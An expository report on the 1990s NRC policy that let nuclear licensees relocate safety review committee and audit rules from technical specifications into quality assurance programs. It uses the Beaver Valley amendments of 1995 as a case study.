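# Moving nuclear safety review committee rules from technical specifications into quality assurance programs

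## Review committees, licenses and quality assurance programs

Safety review committees at American nuclear power plants are standing groups of managers and engineers who check how procedures, proposed changes and operating events affect safety. A plant normally has two. An onsite committee of plant managers advises the plant manager, and an offsite, company-level committee reviews the plant's safety independently of the people who run it. Through the 1970s and 1980s, the rules for both were in the plant's operating license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator of civilian reactors. The company holding the license, called the licensee, could not change the rules without asking the NRC to amend the license. In the 1990s the NRC let licensees move the rules into their quality assurance programs, the documents that describe how they control and check work that affects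 safety. Licensees can change much of these programs without NRC approval.

People in the industry call the move relocation. A licensee can relocate a rule without changing its wording, so the committee keeps the same members and duties. Relocation does change the procedure for amending the rule later. Whether it made the committee rules more flexible or eroded them therefore depends a good deal on how the old and new procedures work, and on what each lets a licensee do before anyone outside the company reviews it.

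### The two committees

The onsite committee, which many plants call the plant operations review committee, draws its members from the heads of departments such as operations, maintenance, engineering and radiation protection. They review new and revised procedures, proposed modifications and tests, and reports of violations and equipment failures. They recommend approval or disapproval to the plant manager, who decides. The members know the plant very well and can meet at short notice. They also report to the manager they advise, and much of what they review is their own departments' work.

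The offsite committee exists largely to make up for that. Its members are senior engineers and managers, and sometimes outside consultants, who report to an executive above the plant manager. They review violations, significant events and the onsite committee's minutes, and they oversee audits, which are planned checks of whether the plant follows its rules.

Both committees also helped the licensee decide when to involve the NRC. If a licensee wanted to alter the plant without prior approval, the onsite committee advised on whether the law allowed it, and the offsite committee later reviewed the reasoning. The committees were among the few checks on changes that the NRC would see only afterwards, so a weak committee would leave those changes less well checked.

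The older technical specifications, the operating limits and rules attached to the license, listed the positions represented on each committee, limited the use of alternates, set a quorum (often the chairman and four others) and listed the subjects for review. The onsite committee typically had to meet at least once a month and the offsite committee at least twice a year. Quorum rules for the offsite committee commonly allowed only a minority of those present to have direct responsibility for running the plant. Numbers and titles varied from plant to plant.

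NRC staff discussed the rules related to review committees in a December 1995 letter, which Dorman (1996) forwarded to the agency's project managers in *Administrative Letter (AL) 95-06, "Relocation of Technical Specifications Administrative Controls"*. Older specifications typically included requirements for reviews and audits, how a plant approved procedures, and which records it had to keep and for how long. Some also provided for an independent safety engineering group, a small team of engineers that the NRC had asked newer plants to set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The audit rules set how often audits had to take place, and those for fire protection included an audit every three years by qualified outside consultants.

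### Technical specifications and license amendments

Technical specifications have their basis in section 182a of the Atomic Energy Act, under which an applicant for an operating license must state specifications that become part of the license. The NRC's regulation on their content is section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or 10 CFR 50.36. As the model safety evaluation that Dorman circulated sets out, it has five categories:

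1. safety limits, and the settings at which protective systems act;
2. limiting conditions for operation, such as the equipment that must be in working order while the reactor runs;
3. surveillance requirements, the tests and inspections that confirm the plant is within its limits;
4. design features;
5. administrative controls, the section on organization, procedures, records, reporting, and review and audit.

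The committee rules belonged to the administrative controls, one of the categories named in the regulation. The regulation does not say which requirements in each category must go into a given plant's specifications, so the NRC had wide discretion. It could put a committee's membership in the license and later decide that it did not belong there, as it did after adopting four criteria in 1993 and 1995 for what must stay.

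A licensee can change a rule in the technical specifications only by license amendment. It applies under 10 CFR 50.90, submitting the new wording, the reasons for it, and its own analysis of whether the change involves a "significant hazards consideration". It also sends a copy to the state where the plant is located. The NRC publishes a notice in the *Federal Register* with its provisional view on the hazards question and ordinarily allows 30 days for comment. In the 1990s, anyone whose interests the amendment might affect had the same 30 days to request a hearing before a licensing board. Meanwhile, the NRC staff review the application and write a safety evaluation. The old rule remains binding until the staff are satisfied and issue the amendment.

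Whether a license amendment involves significant hazards determines when a hearing must take place. In 1980 a federal appeals court held in *Sholly v. NRC* that the agency had to hold a requested hearing before an amendment could take effect. Congress reversed that result in Public Law 97-415, which, according to the NRC's summary, gave the agency 90 days to issue standards for amendments that involve no significant hazards. Interim rules followed on April 6, 1983, and the NRC explained them to licensees in *New Procedures for Providing Public Notice Concerning Issuance of Amendments* (1983). Under 10 CFR 50.92, an amendment meets the standards if it would not significantly raise the probability or consequences of an accident already analyzed, create the possibility of a new kind of accident, or significantly reduce a margin of safety. The NRC may issue such an amendment first and hold the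 hearing later.

A change in a committee's quorum would probably never fail those standards, so the right to a hearing on the committee rules should seldom have caused a long delay. The right was useful more for the notice that came with it, which let a citizen or a state official learn that a licensee wanted a smaller committee or fewer meetings while there was still time to object.

The specifications still burdened licensees, mostly with clerical work. Those that named job titles went out of date whenever a company reorganized, and the staff letter of 1995 gives this as the reason licensees so often asked to amend the administrative controls. A company that merged two departments might need a federal license amendment to update the membership of its onsite committee. That is a fair complaint about job titles, but it has less force against a rule that keeps the plant's own managers in the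 minority at offsite committee meetings. The older specifications contained both kinds of rule.

### Appendix B, Regulatory Guide 1.33 and ANSI N18.7

The committee rules moved into the quality assurance program description, which has its own legal basis. Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, the NRC's *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, has 18 criteria, on matters from design control and purchasing to corrective action and audits. An applicant for an operating license makes the safety case for its plant in a safety analysis report, which must describe the managerial and administrative controls the applicant will use to operate safely. That report either contains the quality assurance program description or refers to it.

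Appendix B is binding but general. Its criteria require planned audits and people independent enough to find problems and get them fixed. The details of how a review committee works are in two lower-level documents, a regulatory guide and an industry standard.

The second revision of Regulatory Guide 1.33 dates from February 1978. A regulatory guide describes a method the NRC staff accepts for meeting the regulations. It binds a licensee once the licensee has committed to it, usually by stating in its quality assurance program that it will follow the guide, with any exceptions listed. Regulatory Guide 1.33 endorses ANSI N18.7, the industry standard on administrative controls and quality assurance for operating plants, which covers independent review, audits and the handling of procedures. The standard sets a maximum of two years between audits.

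A licensee that had committed to N18.7 still had rules on review and audit after it removed the committee rules from its license. Some of the N18.7 rules were the same as those in the license, and others were less specific.

That overlap goes back to the beginning. According to the foreword to the American Nuclear Society's *Managerial, Administrative, and Quality Assurance Controls for the Operational Phase* (2012), the successor to N18.7, work on the first edition started in 1969, before there were formal quality assurance requirements for operating plants. Until then, the administrative controls in the technical specifications had covered much of what was later called quality assurance. The first edition appeared in 1972. A separate committee of mechanical engineers was writing quality assurance standards at the same time, the NRC endorsed documents from both groups, and the attempt to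 combine them into a single standard produced the 1976 edition. Given this history, relocation looks more like removing a duplication some twenty years old than discarding rules, which counts in its favor if the two sets of rules really did match.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the society revised the standard to include the accident's administrative lessons. It published the revision in 1982 and further editions in 1988 and 1994. The NRC never revised Regulatory Guide 1.33 to endorse any of these editions, and plants kept using the 1976 edition. A licensee that relocated its committee rules in 1995 by committing to the endorsed standard was therefore relying on a text written before the accident. Other NRC requirements had by then incorporated many of the lessons, but some of those requirements, such as the one for an independent safety engineering group, were in the administrative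 controls and were also candidates for relocation.

### The 1983 rule on changes to quality assurance programs

Before 1983, no regulation required licensees to tell the NRC when they changed a quality assurance program that the agency had accepted. As a result, some licensees changed their programs without informing the agency, as the NRC (1983) reported in its agenda of pending rules for the end of 1982. The NRC proposed a rule to correct this in July 1981 and issued the final version, 10 CFR 50.54(a), on January 10, 1983.

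The Commission's explanation of the rule appears in a later petition by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy organization. Norry (1995) forwarded the petition to the NRC's research office in *Petition for Rulemaking (PRM-50-62) by the Nuclear Energy Institute*. The Commission wrote that "in a few cases" the unreported changes had led to programs that its staff could not accept and that did not conform to all of its regulations. It feared that such changes might reduce a program until serious deficiencies arose in a plant's design, construction or operation.

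The passage identifies a danger and a small number of bad quality assurance programs, but no accident. For some years licensees had controlled these programs without oversight, and some of the programs had got worse. The committee rules were protected from this at the time because they were in the license. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Energy Institute; Receipt of a Petition for Rulemaking* (1995), the agency later allowed them into the quality assurance program because of the change controls in 50.54(a). Relocation therefore depended on the 1983 rule, and any proposal to loosen that rule would also loosen the control of the committees.

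In June 1983 the engineering firm Black & Veatch (1983) wrote to the NRC that the rule now required each licensee to supply a description of its current quality assurance program. Once a description was accepted, the licensee could change it without prior approval if the change did not reduce the commitments in it, and report the change to the NRC afterwards. Changes that reduced those commitments needed NRC approval first.

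One half of this test compares the new text with the old to determine whether the licensee now promises less. For the other half, as Travers (1998) explained for the NRC staff in *Partial Granting of Petition for Rulemaking Submitted by the Nuclear Energy Institute*, licensees in practice measured their changes against Appendix B as elaborated in the regulatory guides, the endorsed standards and the staff's review plan. Neither half measures accident risk, so cutting an offsite committee's meetings from four a year to two would be a reduction, however little it affected the reactor.

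The licensee applied the test first, though, and the NRC saw the result later. For example, *Annual Report of Changes to the Boston Edison Quality Assurance Program Description* (Harrington, 1984) listed 28 changes made in one year at Boston Edison's Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. The company had checked whether each change deleted a requirement or made one less stringent, and had concluded that none of the 28 was a reduction in commitment.

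Many of the 28 changes plainly did not weaken the quality assurance program. Several answered NRC comments, and others added new forms for reporting problems or updated an organization chart. But one change abolished the position of Director of Nuclear Operations Review, and four ended the quality assurance department's review of documents outside the program's formal scope. Another corrected "bi-annual", which the company took to mean twice a year, to "biennial", or every other year, which on paper cut the frequency to a quarter. This was very likely a true correction, since it responded to NRC comments. There may have been equally good grounds for the other changes, but the report does not give them. It describes each change in a sentence or two and then repeats the statement that the program still satisfies Appendix B and the accepted commitments. An inspector who doubted one of these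 judgments would have had to ask for the reasons behind it.

If a change reduced a commitment, the text in the NRC's *Changes to Quality Assurance Programs* (1999) required the licensee to send every affected page with a letter identifying the change, the reason for it, and the basis for concluding that the program would still satisfy Appendix B. The change counted as accepted when the licensee received a letter from the NRC saying so, or 60 days after submittal, whichever came first.

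Silence does amount to approval, at least in the 1999 wording, which the NRC still had on its website in January 2009. The 60-day clause is probably older, since the NRC did not present it as new when it amended the rule in 1999 to add six kinds of change that a licensee could make without approval. The text does not provide for pausing the 60 days while the staff ask questions.

Changes could well have gone through by default, though how often they did is a separate question. Boston Edison submitted its program description in July 1983, and the NRC approved it seven months later, in February 1984. Reviewing a whole program is a bigger job than reviewing a single change, and the 60-day clause may not have applied to it. Still, an office working at that pace would have let many smaller submittals pass unread. With a license amendment, the same delay would have left the old rule in force.

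A change under 50.54(a) required no notice in the *Federal Register* and gave the public no opportunity for a hearing, even when it reduced a commitment. The NRC seems to have seen this as one of the advantages of relocation. In its 1995 notice, it asked whether a test that brought hearings back would cancel the advantage of removing the committee rules from the license.

### Changes under 10 CFR 50.59

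The NRC was referring to the test in 10 CFR 50.59, the rule for changes to the plant itself. The 1990s version let a licensee change the plant or procedures described in the safety analysis report, and run tests not described there, without prior approval. The licensee needed a license amendment if the change affected the technical specifications or involved an "unreviewed safety question".

A change involved an unreviewed safety question if it met any one of these conditions:

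- it might increase the probability or the consequences of an accident, or of a malfunction of equipment important to safety, that the report had already evaluated;
- it might create the possibility of an accident or malfunction of a different type;
- it reduced the margin of safety defined in the basis for any technical specification.

The licensee made this evaluation itself, kept it on file, and sent the NRC a summary once a year or with the regular updates of the safety analysis report. A change that involved an unreviewed safety question required a license amendment, with public notice and the opportunity for a hearing. The NRC (1999) revised the section in October 1999.

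The conditions resemble the "no significant hazards" standards for amendments, and both suit equipment such as pumps and valves. An engineer can calculate how a smaller pump would affect core cooling, but no one knows how to calculate the effect of a smaller quorum on the probability of an accident. A licensee applying 50.59 to its committee rules could therefore nearly always find no unreviewed safety question. Under 50.54(a), the same cut in the quorum would need NRC approval or 60 days without a reply from the NRC. The table gives the rules as they stood in the 1990s, with the 60-day clause in its 1999 wording.

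| Route for a change | Who decides | When the NRC learns | Can the public ask for a hearing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| License amendment (10 CFR 50.90 to 50.92) | NRC | Before the change | Yes, though the hearing may come after the amendment takes effect |
| Quality assurance program, no reduction in commitment (10 CFR 50.54(a)) | Licensee | Afterwards, in a periodic report | No |
| Quality assurance program, reduction in commitment (10 CFR 50.54(a)) | NRC, or acceptance by default after 60 days | Before the change | No |
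| Plant or procedures, no unreviewed safety question and no change to the technical specifications (10 CFR 50.59) | Licensee | Afterwards, in a periodic summary | No |
| Plant or procedures, with an unreviewed safety question or a change to the technical specifications (10 CFR 50.59) | NRC, by license amendment | Before the change | Yes |

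## The 1993 policy and the 1995 rule on what must stay in the license

From 1982 to 1995, the NRC worked out which rules a licensee should be able to change only by license amendment. For most of that time, its staff and the industry were thinking about equipment, and the criteria they settled on concern instruments, pressures, pumps and valves. The NRC then applied the general intent of those criteria to the rules on review committees. Whether it was allowed to do so depends on how one reads a few words of regulation.

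### How the specifications grew after 1969

The regulation on technical specifications, 10 CFR 50.36, dates from December 17, 1968. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, said then that specifications would deal with preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, especially with the physical barriers that contain radioactive material. Each plant's specifications would come from the analyses in its safety analysis report. But the regulation also let the Commission add any other specifications it found appropriate, and set no criteria for choosing them.

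From 1969 on, regulators put essentially all of the agency's other requirements for running a reactor into technical specifications, as the NRC recounted in the Federal Register (1995). Applications to amend the specifications rose several-fold. The NRC attributed this partly to the lack of criteria, and it believed that the volume had distracted its staff and the licensees from the most important requirements. It called the result "an adverse but unquantifiable impact on safety".

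One commenter on the 1995 rule found it curious that an agency and an industry that could calculate the risks of nuclear power could not calculate this one, and suggested that the impact might not exist. The Commission replied that every regulatory approach involves uncertainty and that it would not let uncertainty delay an improvement.

That answer is weak, and the Commission had a better one. When a licensee fails to meet a limiting condition for operation, it must shut the reactor down or take whatever other action the specifications allow. Limits on minor equipment could therefore force shutdowns and power changes that disturbed the plant for little benefit, and the NRC expected shorter specifications to cause fewer of them. This argument does not support moving the committee rules. A missed committee meeting violated the license but did not require a shutdown, so the burden of the old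 system for the committees was paperwork and attention.

### The search for criteria, 1982 to 1992

On March 30, 1982, the NRC proposed dividing specifications into two classes. Technical specifications proper would stay in the license, and any change to them would need prior approval. Licensees could make most changes to the rest, the "supplemental specifications", without prior approval, and the staff would review those changes much as they reviewed plant changes under 10 CFR 50.59. The agency deferred the proposal because it had trouble defining which specifications belonged in which class and had more urgent licensing work.

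The 1982 plan would have kept the less important rules in one category with one procedure for changing them. The NRC eventually spread them among safety analysis reports, quality assurance programs, security plans and other documents, each with its own procedure for changes.

Two groups returned to the problem in 1985. An NRC task group, the Technical Specifications Improvement Project, reported on September 30, and a subcommittee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, reported the next day. Both wanted the NRC to adopt criteria for the content of specifications. The agency and the owners groups, which bring together licensees with reactors from the same manufacturer, would then rewrite the model specifications. Many requirements would move to other documents, including the quality assurance plan. The NRC summarized the proposals as allowing changes to these documents without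 a license amendment or prior approval. That was not quite right for quality assurance programs, because since 1983 10 CFR 50.54(a) had required approval for reductions in commitment.

The Commission published an interim policy on February 6, 1987. Miraglia (1990) later gave the full text to an internal NRC review committee in *CRGR Briefing on the New Standard Technical Specifications (STS)*. The policy set three criteria for what had to stay in the specifications and listed four systems that also had to stay because experience and risk studies had shown their importance. A licensee had to apply the criteria to all of its operating limits together and could not use them to remove just one.

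The Commission knew that the policy would leave more changes to licensees, and it set conditions. A licensee that used the policy needed administrative controls to ensure that a group of technical supervisors from several disciplines, including plant operations, reviewed its changes under 50.59. If it moved limits into plant procedures, its revised specifications had to contain administrative controls on how it maintained and carried out those procedures. The NRC also promised to pay more attention to administrative controls in general. In 1987, the Commission was counting on review groups and on administrative rules in the license to make it safe to move the operating limits. When licensees later moved the committee rules as well, they took some of those rules out of the license.

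Commissioner Asselstine disapproved of the interim policy. He wanted the NRC to strengthen the 50.59 process before giving licensees more freedom under it, and he thought some important requirements, such as those for fire protection, would become harder to enforce. The NRC's fire protection regulation did not cover plants licensed since the start of 1979, 33 of which had full-power licenses when he objected, so the agency had put enforceable fire requirements in their specifications and license conditions. Under the policy, requirements for fire detectors, suppression systems and barriers could move to the safety analysis report. Asselstine quoted the NRC staff's admission that its ability to fine a licensee over some relocated requirements would be "somewhat diminished". He asked the Commission to at least treat a breach of a relocated safety provision like a breach of the specifications.

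The staff tried the criteria on the specifications of two plants, Wolf Creek in Kansas and Limerick in Pennsylvania, and worked through the model texts with the owners groups. By December 1990 the draft had about 15,000 pages and about 4,000 changes, according to an NRC record of a briefing that month. The NRC issued the improved standard technical specifications in September 1992, in five reports, one for each reactor design family. When the NRC staff and the industry first developed the criteria, the industry had not wanted to take up administrative controls. Both later saw a benefit in revising those controls and did so separately from the criteria.

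### The Trojan standard and the four criteria

The Commission took its general standard from a 1979 case about the Trojan plant in Oregon, *Portland General Electric Company*, ALAB-531. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Appeal Board, which heard appeals within the NRC, held that technical specifications were for matters where a reactor had to run under strict limits, because without them something could go wrong that would pose an "immediate threat" to the public. The model evaluation that Dorman circulated quotes this passage.

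The word "immediate" makes the standard hard to meet. A limit on reactor pressure can meet it, but a rule on how long to keep records cannot, however useful. The Commission called the standard subjective and wrote the criteria to make it more precise. By the final policy of July 22, 1993, there were four criteria, and a requirement that met any one of them was to stay in the specifications. The examples below come from a May 1988 NRC staff review and from the Commission's discussion.

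1. **Detecting leaks.** This criterion covers installed instruments that detect, and show in the control room, a significant abnormal degradation of the reactor coolant pressure boundary, the vessel and piping that hold the cooling water. Instruments that detect an actual leak stay. Earthquake sensors and monitors for loose parts may move.
2. **Starting conditions.** This covers any process variable, design feature or operating restriction that is an initial condition in the analysis of a design basis accident or transient, meaning an accident or disturbance that the plant's design must withstand. The event must involve the failure of a barrier against the release of fission products, or a challenge to it. The curves that limit combinations of pressure and temperature in the reactor stay.
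3. **Main safety equipment.** This covers any structure, system or component on the "primary success path", the main sequence of equipment that acts to limit the consequences of such an event. An automatic shutdown when the neutron level is too high stays. A block on withdrawing control rods that serves only as a backup to it may move.
4. **Lessons from experience and risk studies.** This covers any structure, system or component whose importance for public safety is evident from operating experience or from probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely accidents are and how severe they would be. One example is the standby liquid control system, which can shut down a boiling water reactor by injecting a neutron absorber if the control rods fail.

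The criterion on starting conditions originally covered only process variables, but the staff's 1988 review led the Commission to widen it. The 1993 policy made experience and risk studies a criterion, replacing the 1987 list of four systems. This criterion was the most disputed. Seven commenters on the interim policy had opposed using risk assessment to define what specifications contain, and an industry commenter on the 1995 rule thought the criterion went beyond what adequate protection required. It allows a requirement to stay in the license based on experience alone, without a supporting accident analysis.

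### Comments on enforceability

Grimes (1994), writing for the NRC to a member of the public, enclosed the 1993 policy with its account of the comments on the interim version. Of the 29 commenters, 23 were from the industry, three were government agencies and three were interested members of the public. Twenty-five were generally supportive, three were not, and one was neutral. Because most commenters were from the industry, these figures are poor evidence of wider support. The policy they supported also concerned operating limits.

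The Commission made the policy final without asking for comments again, although its staff had recommended in March 1993 that it publish a draft for comment first (Taylor, 1994, *Proposed Rulemaking Package for 10 CFR 50.36, "Technical Specifications"*). It invited comments afterwards, to use in writing a rule. By June 1994 it had received one, a licensee's general statement of support.

The three opponents of the interim policy mainly feared that requirements would be "less enforceable" in other documents. The Commission largely conceded this, but answered that some requirements should be in documents that were not directly enforceable in the way technical specifications were, and that licensees could change without prior approval. It considered this degree of control proportionate to the requirements' importance for safety. If a requirement did not fit into a document with an established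 procedure for changes, the staff would decide case by case whether it needed an enforceable control.

The Commission's wording on enforcement had also softened. In 1987 it required licensees to comply with the specifications and with their commitments in licensee-controlled documents. In 1993 it still required compliance with the specifications but only "expected" licensees to keep the commitments, and it repeated this distinction in 1995. The change probably weakened the committee rules less than it weakened many other relocated requirements, because 10 CFR 50.54(a) requires a licensee to carry out the quality assurance program it has described to the NRC.

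When a commenter raised enforceability again in 1995, the Commission denied that relocation would adversely affect its ability to act on "safety-significant issues". That is consistent with its 1993 answer only if nothing significant to safety is ever relocated. The four criteria give some assurance of this for operating limits, but the Commission had no comparable criteria for committees.

The NRC had also promised in 1987 to work with the industry on a standard for reviews under 50.59, and to give that standard regulatory status. An industry body published guidelines in June 1989, nearly all licensees adopted them, and the NRC staff saw the reviews improve. But the NRC and the industry still disagreed on some points, and the guidelines went beyond what 50.59 required in some ways. In 1993 the Commission declined to endorse them and pointed instead to a new procedure for its inspectors.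 Licensees were therefore voluntarily following a better standard than the regulation.

The Commission also loosened the interim policy by no longer insisting that licensees adopt all of the new model specifications. By 1993 it had concluded that a licensee could improve safety by adopting parts of them, though it still gave complete conversions the highest priority. The change made it easier for a licensee to ask to move its administrative controls while leaving its old operating limits as they were.

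### Marvin Lewis and the right to intervene

Marvin Lewis, of Philadelphia, wrote to the NRC's chairman with concerns about Generic Letters 93-07 and 93-08, which the agency had issued to carry out the new policy. He argued that if operating limits moved to the safety analysis report, licensees could change them without applying for a license amendment, and interested people would have no opportunity to intervene. Besides commenting, an intervenor becomes a party to a hearing and can put disputed points to a licensing board, which must rule on them.

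Brian Grimes, an NRC division director, answered on February 25, 1994. He explained the Trojan standard and wrote that established processes, such as 50.59, would control the relocated requirements and included tests to determine which changes needed NRC approval. He also wrote that the NRC shared Lewis's concern about participation and would welcome his comments "as public notices are issued".

This answered only part of Lewis's point. Changes that raised an unreviewed safety question still needed a license amendment, so Lewis lost nothing there as long as the licensee classified them correctly. All other changes to the relocated limits would be made without an amendment notice, so the invitation to comment on notices was of little use. Grimes neither denied that the chance to intervene would disappear in those cases nor argued that it was worth giving up.

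The reply fits the committee rules even less well. Letter 93-07, one of the two that troubled Lewis, dealt with administrative controls. In it, the staff recommended moving the rules on auditing security and emergency plans out of the specifications. Later changes to rules that moved to the quality assurance program would bring no hearings. The protection Grimes described for operating limits also became weaker later in the decade. In July 1998, according to NRC (1999), the staff proposed changing 50.59 to let licensees make changes without prior approval if the changes only minimally increased the probability or consequences of an accident.

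Others were making much the same argument in a formal proceeding. The licensee of the Perry plant in Ohio had moved a schedule for withdrawing samples of reactor vessel material from its specifications to its safety analysis report. Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy, a citizens' group, and Susan Hiatt contended that this violated section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act, which provides for hearings on license amendments. A licensing board ruled in 1992 that they lacked standing. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order (Ruling on Motions for Summary Disposition)* (1995) recounts that the Commission reversed that ruling in 1993, which was before Grimes wrote to Lewis.

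The complaint came up again in comments on the 1995 rule, when one commenter objected that relocation would reduce the number of amendment cases in which the public could take part. The Commission replied that a licensee would need a license amendment to relocate anything, and that the public could take part in that. This is true, but it gives the public an opportunity when the rule moves, and the wording may not change at all at that point. Someone who objects to a smaller quorum three years later has no such opportunity. The Commission also said in its reply that one goal of the program was to reduce the number of amendment requests.

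### The 1995 rule and "review and audit"

The NRC staff had suggested applying the 1993 policy without changing the regulation, but the Commission wanted the criteria in the regulation itself. After receiving three comment letters, it published the final rule on July 19, 1995, at 60 FR 36953, and the rule took effect on August 18. The rule added the four criteria to 10 CFR 50.36(c)(2), the paragraph on limiting conditions for operation, and did not change (c)(5), the paragraph on administrative controls. Licensees could keep their existing specifications.

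Paragraph (c)(5) defines administrative controls as the provisions on organization and management, procedures, recordkeeping, review and audit, and reporting that are "necessary to assure operation of the facility in a safe manner". Because review and audit is on this list, anyone moving the committee rules out of the specifications had to explain how a listed subject could be removed. The same words were still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*.

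One of the 1995 commenters asked the Commission to apply the same or similar criteria to administrative controls. The Commission declined, explaining in the Federal Register that the criteria applied to safety functions and could not be "appropriately applied" to administrative controls. It added that the staff, in cooperation with the industry, had been improving those controls separately by "using the intent of the criteria". The aim was to find the best set of requirements and remove those that duplicated other regulations, while still meeting the minimum set by 50.36 and the Atomic Energy Act. The passage is on page 36957, but the model evaluation circulated by Dorman gives the page as 36958 and misprints the rule's opening page as 36593.

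The staff based their legal argument for relocation on that passage. In the model evaluation, they read (c)(5) as covering only information that the Commission considered essential to safe operation and that other regulations did not already cover adequately. They concluded that a requirement could be removed from the administrative controls if (c)(5) did not specifically require it and it was not otherwise needed to prevent an immediate threat (the Trojan standard). They thought the review and audit rules could be removed because existing regulations and the commitments in the quality assurance program covered them adequately.

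This argument is a good one for the details of the committee rules. Paragraph (c)(5) requires what is "necessary" and specifies no membership, quorum or meeting schedule. The Act largely leaves it to the Commission to judge what is necessary, and few people would think a list of job titles qualified. Appendix B requires audits and 50.54(a) controls changes to the quality assurance program, so the rules were moving to a document with legal force. Courts at the time also generally deferred to an agency's reading of its own regulations.

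The argument gives weaker support for removing review and audit altogether. A rule can be necessary for safe operation without being necessary to prevent an immediate threat, and hardly any administrative control would meet the Trojan standard. Recordkeeping and reporting would certainly fail it, yet the regulation lists both. Section 50.36(a) also requires an applicant to summarize the reasons for its proposed specifications, except those on administrative controls. This suggests that the drafters did not expect administrative controls to follow from an accident analysis. A standard for limits on reactor operation is therefore a poor guide to which administrative controls they wanted in the license.

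The staff's reasoning about duplication is also partly circular. The staff argued that once the review and audit provisions were in the quality assurance program, they were unnecessary in the specifications. That argument would apply to any rule that a licensee copied into a second document. Some of the rules had been in ANSI N18.7 all along, so the duplication already existed, but when a licensee had to add a rule to its quality assurance program in order to move it, the move created the duplication, and the new copy was easier to change than the old one.

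The intent of the criteria does not clearly favor relocation either. Under the fourth criterion, equipment can stay in the specifications because of operating experience. Similar reasoning about organizational rules would have favored keeping those on independent safety engineering groups, which the NRC had required because of what it learned from Three Mile Island. The staff allowed these rules to be moved out for three reasons: no regulation specifically required them in the specifications, they were not needed to avert an immediate threat, and 50.54(a) would control later changes. The staff does not seem to have considered what operating experience had shown.

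The NRC very probably had the authority to move rules on quorums, titles and meeting schedules out of the technical specifications. Its authority to remove the whole subject was more doubtful. The Commission could have settled that question in 1995 by deleting "review and audit" from (c)(5) when it amended the paragraph on operating limits. It would then have had to propose the deletion openly and answer comments on it.

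## Beaver Valley, 1995: audit intervals leave the license

On August 31, 1995, six weeks after the Commission published its rule on technical specifications, the NRC staff approved license amendments 191 and 74 for the two reactors at the Beaver Valley plant in Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The amendments took most of the rules on how often the plant had to audit itself out of the license and allowed longer gaps between several of the audits. The rules on the review committees' membership, meetings and duties stayed in the license.

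### The application and the partial withdrawal

Duquesne Light Company, which held the licenses with four other utilities, had applied exactly a year earlier. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Biweekly Notice* (1994) of December 21 listed eight proposed changes, four of them about audits. The company proposed to delete the audit intervals from its specifications, remove the reviews and audits of its emergency and security plans, drop a yearly independent inspection of fire protection, and add two audits. The other changes dealt with job titles, equipment inspection programs, an outdated reference, and conditions on Unit 2's license that the company had already met.

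The job titles illustrate the clerical burden licensees complained about. After a reorganization, the "Vice President, Nuclear Group" became the "Senior Vice President, Nuclear Power Division", with the same duties, and the old title appeared in many places in the specifications.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notice of Partial Withdrawal of Application for Amendment to Facility Operating License* (1995) records that on May 18, 1995, the company withdrew two of its requests, the changes to the fire protection audits and a 25 percent grace period on all audit intervals. The grace period would have let a yearly audit slip to 15 months and a two-year audit to 30. The specifications already allowed the same slack for equipment tests, so the request had a precedent. But 30 months exceeded the maximum interval between audits in ANSI N18.7, the standard the staff relied on in approving the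 longer audit intervals. The notice gives no reason for either withdrawal.

### Audit intervals before and after

The "before" column in the table comes from Unit 2's original specifications. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval package, *Beaver Valley Power Station, Unit Nos. 1 and 2* (1995), contains the new license pages and has the same audit list for both units.

| Audit | Longest interval before | Rule after August 1995 |
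|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the technical specifications and license conditions | 12 months | Set by safety significance, at most 2 years; interval outside the license |
| Performance, training and qualifications of the staff | 12 months | Set by safety significance, at most 2 years; interval outside the license |
| Results of actions to correct deficiencies affecting nuclear safety | 6 months | Set by safety significance, at most 2 years; interval outside the license |
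| Activities required by the quality assurance program | 24 months | Set by safety significance, at most 2 years; interval outside the license |
| Emergency plan and its procedures | 12 months | Removed from the license; emergency plan and NRC regulations apply |
| Security plan and its procedures | 12 months | Removed from the license; security plan and NRC regulations apply |
| Fire protection program and its procedures | 24 months | Unchanged, in the license |
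| Independent fire protection inspection and audit | 12 months | Unchanged, in the license |
| Fire protection inspection and audit by an outside consultant | 36 months | Unchanged, in the license |
| Offsite dose calculation manual | Not listed | Subject added to the license; at most 2 years, interval outside the license |
| Process control program for radioactive waste | Not listed | Subject added to the license; at most 2 years, interval outside the license |

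The two-year limit for the audit of quality assurance activities moved but did not change. The limits for the audits of compliance, staff and corrective action moved and also became longer, which cut the minimum number of audits on those three subjects from eight to three every two years.

The maximum interval between audits of corrective action grew the most, from six months to two years. These audits check whether the plant's fixes for safety problems have worked, so a failed fix could now go undetected by them for much longer. The offsite committee might still notice the failure sooner, because it continued to review significant events and could call for an audit of any subject.

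Duquesne Light was to perform the audits at a frequency "commensurate with their safety significance", and it would judge that significance itself. The old specifications required each audit "at least once" in a given period, so the company could already audit weak departments more often. The only new freedom was to audit less often. That might have helped safety if auditors spent the time saved on departments in trouble, but the new rule did not require this.

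The two added audits cover the manual for calculating radiation doses to the public from the plant's releases and the program for processing and packaging radioactive waste. The staff welcomed both as additional commitments. The amendments added requirements to the license as well as removing some.

The argument that the license merely repeated other rules is strongest for the emergency and security plans. NRC regulations at the time required a review of each program at least every 12 months, the same interval as in the specifications, so removing the duplicate did not change the plant's duty.

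### ANSI N18.7 and the stricter rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* applied the Trojan standard and found that review and audit met none of the four criteria for operating limits. The staff wrote that repeating the audit requirements in the license did not make the plant safer, because Appendix B already required audits and the company had committed to N18.7. They accepted the longer audit intervals as "in accordance with ANSI N18.7". 10 CFR 50.54(a) would apply to any later reduction in the commitment.

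The point about repetition is sound for the audit of quality assurance activities, which the license and the standard both required every two years. It fails for the audit of corrective action, which the license required every six months and the standard only every two years. By removing the license rule, the NRC gave up the requirement for more frequent audits.

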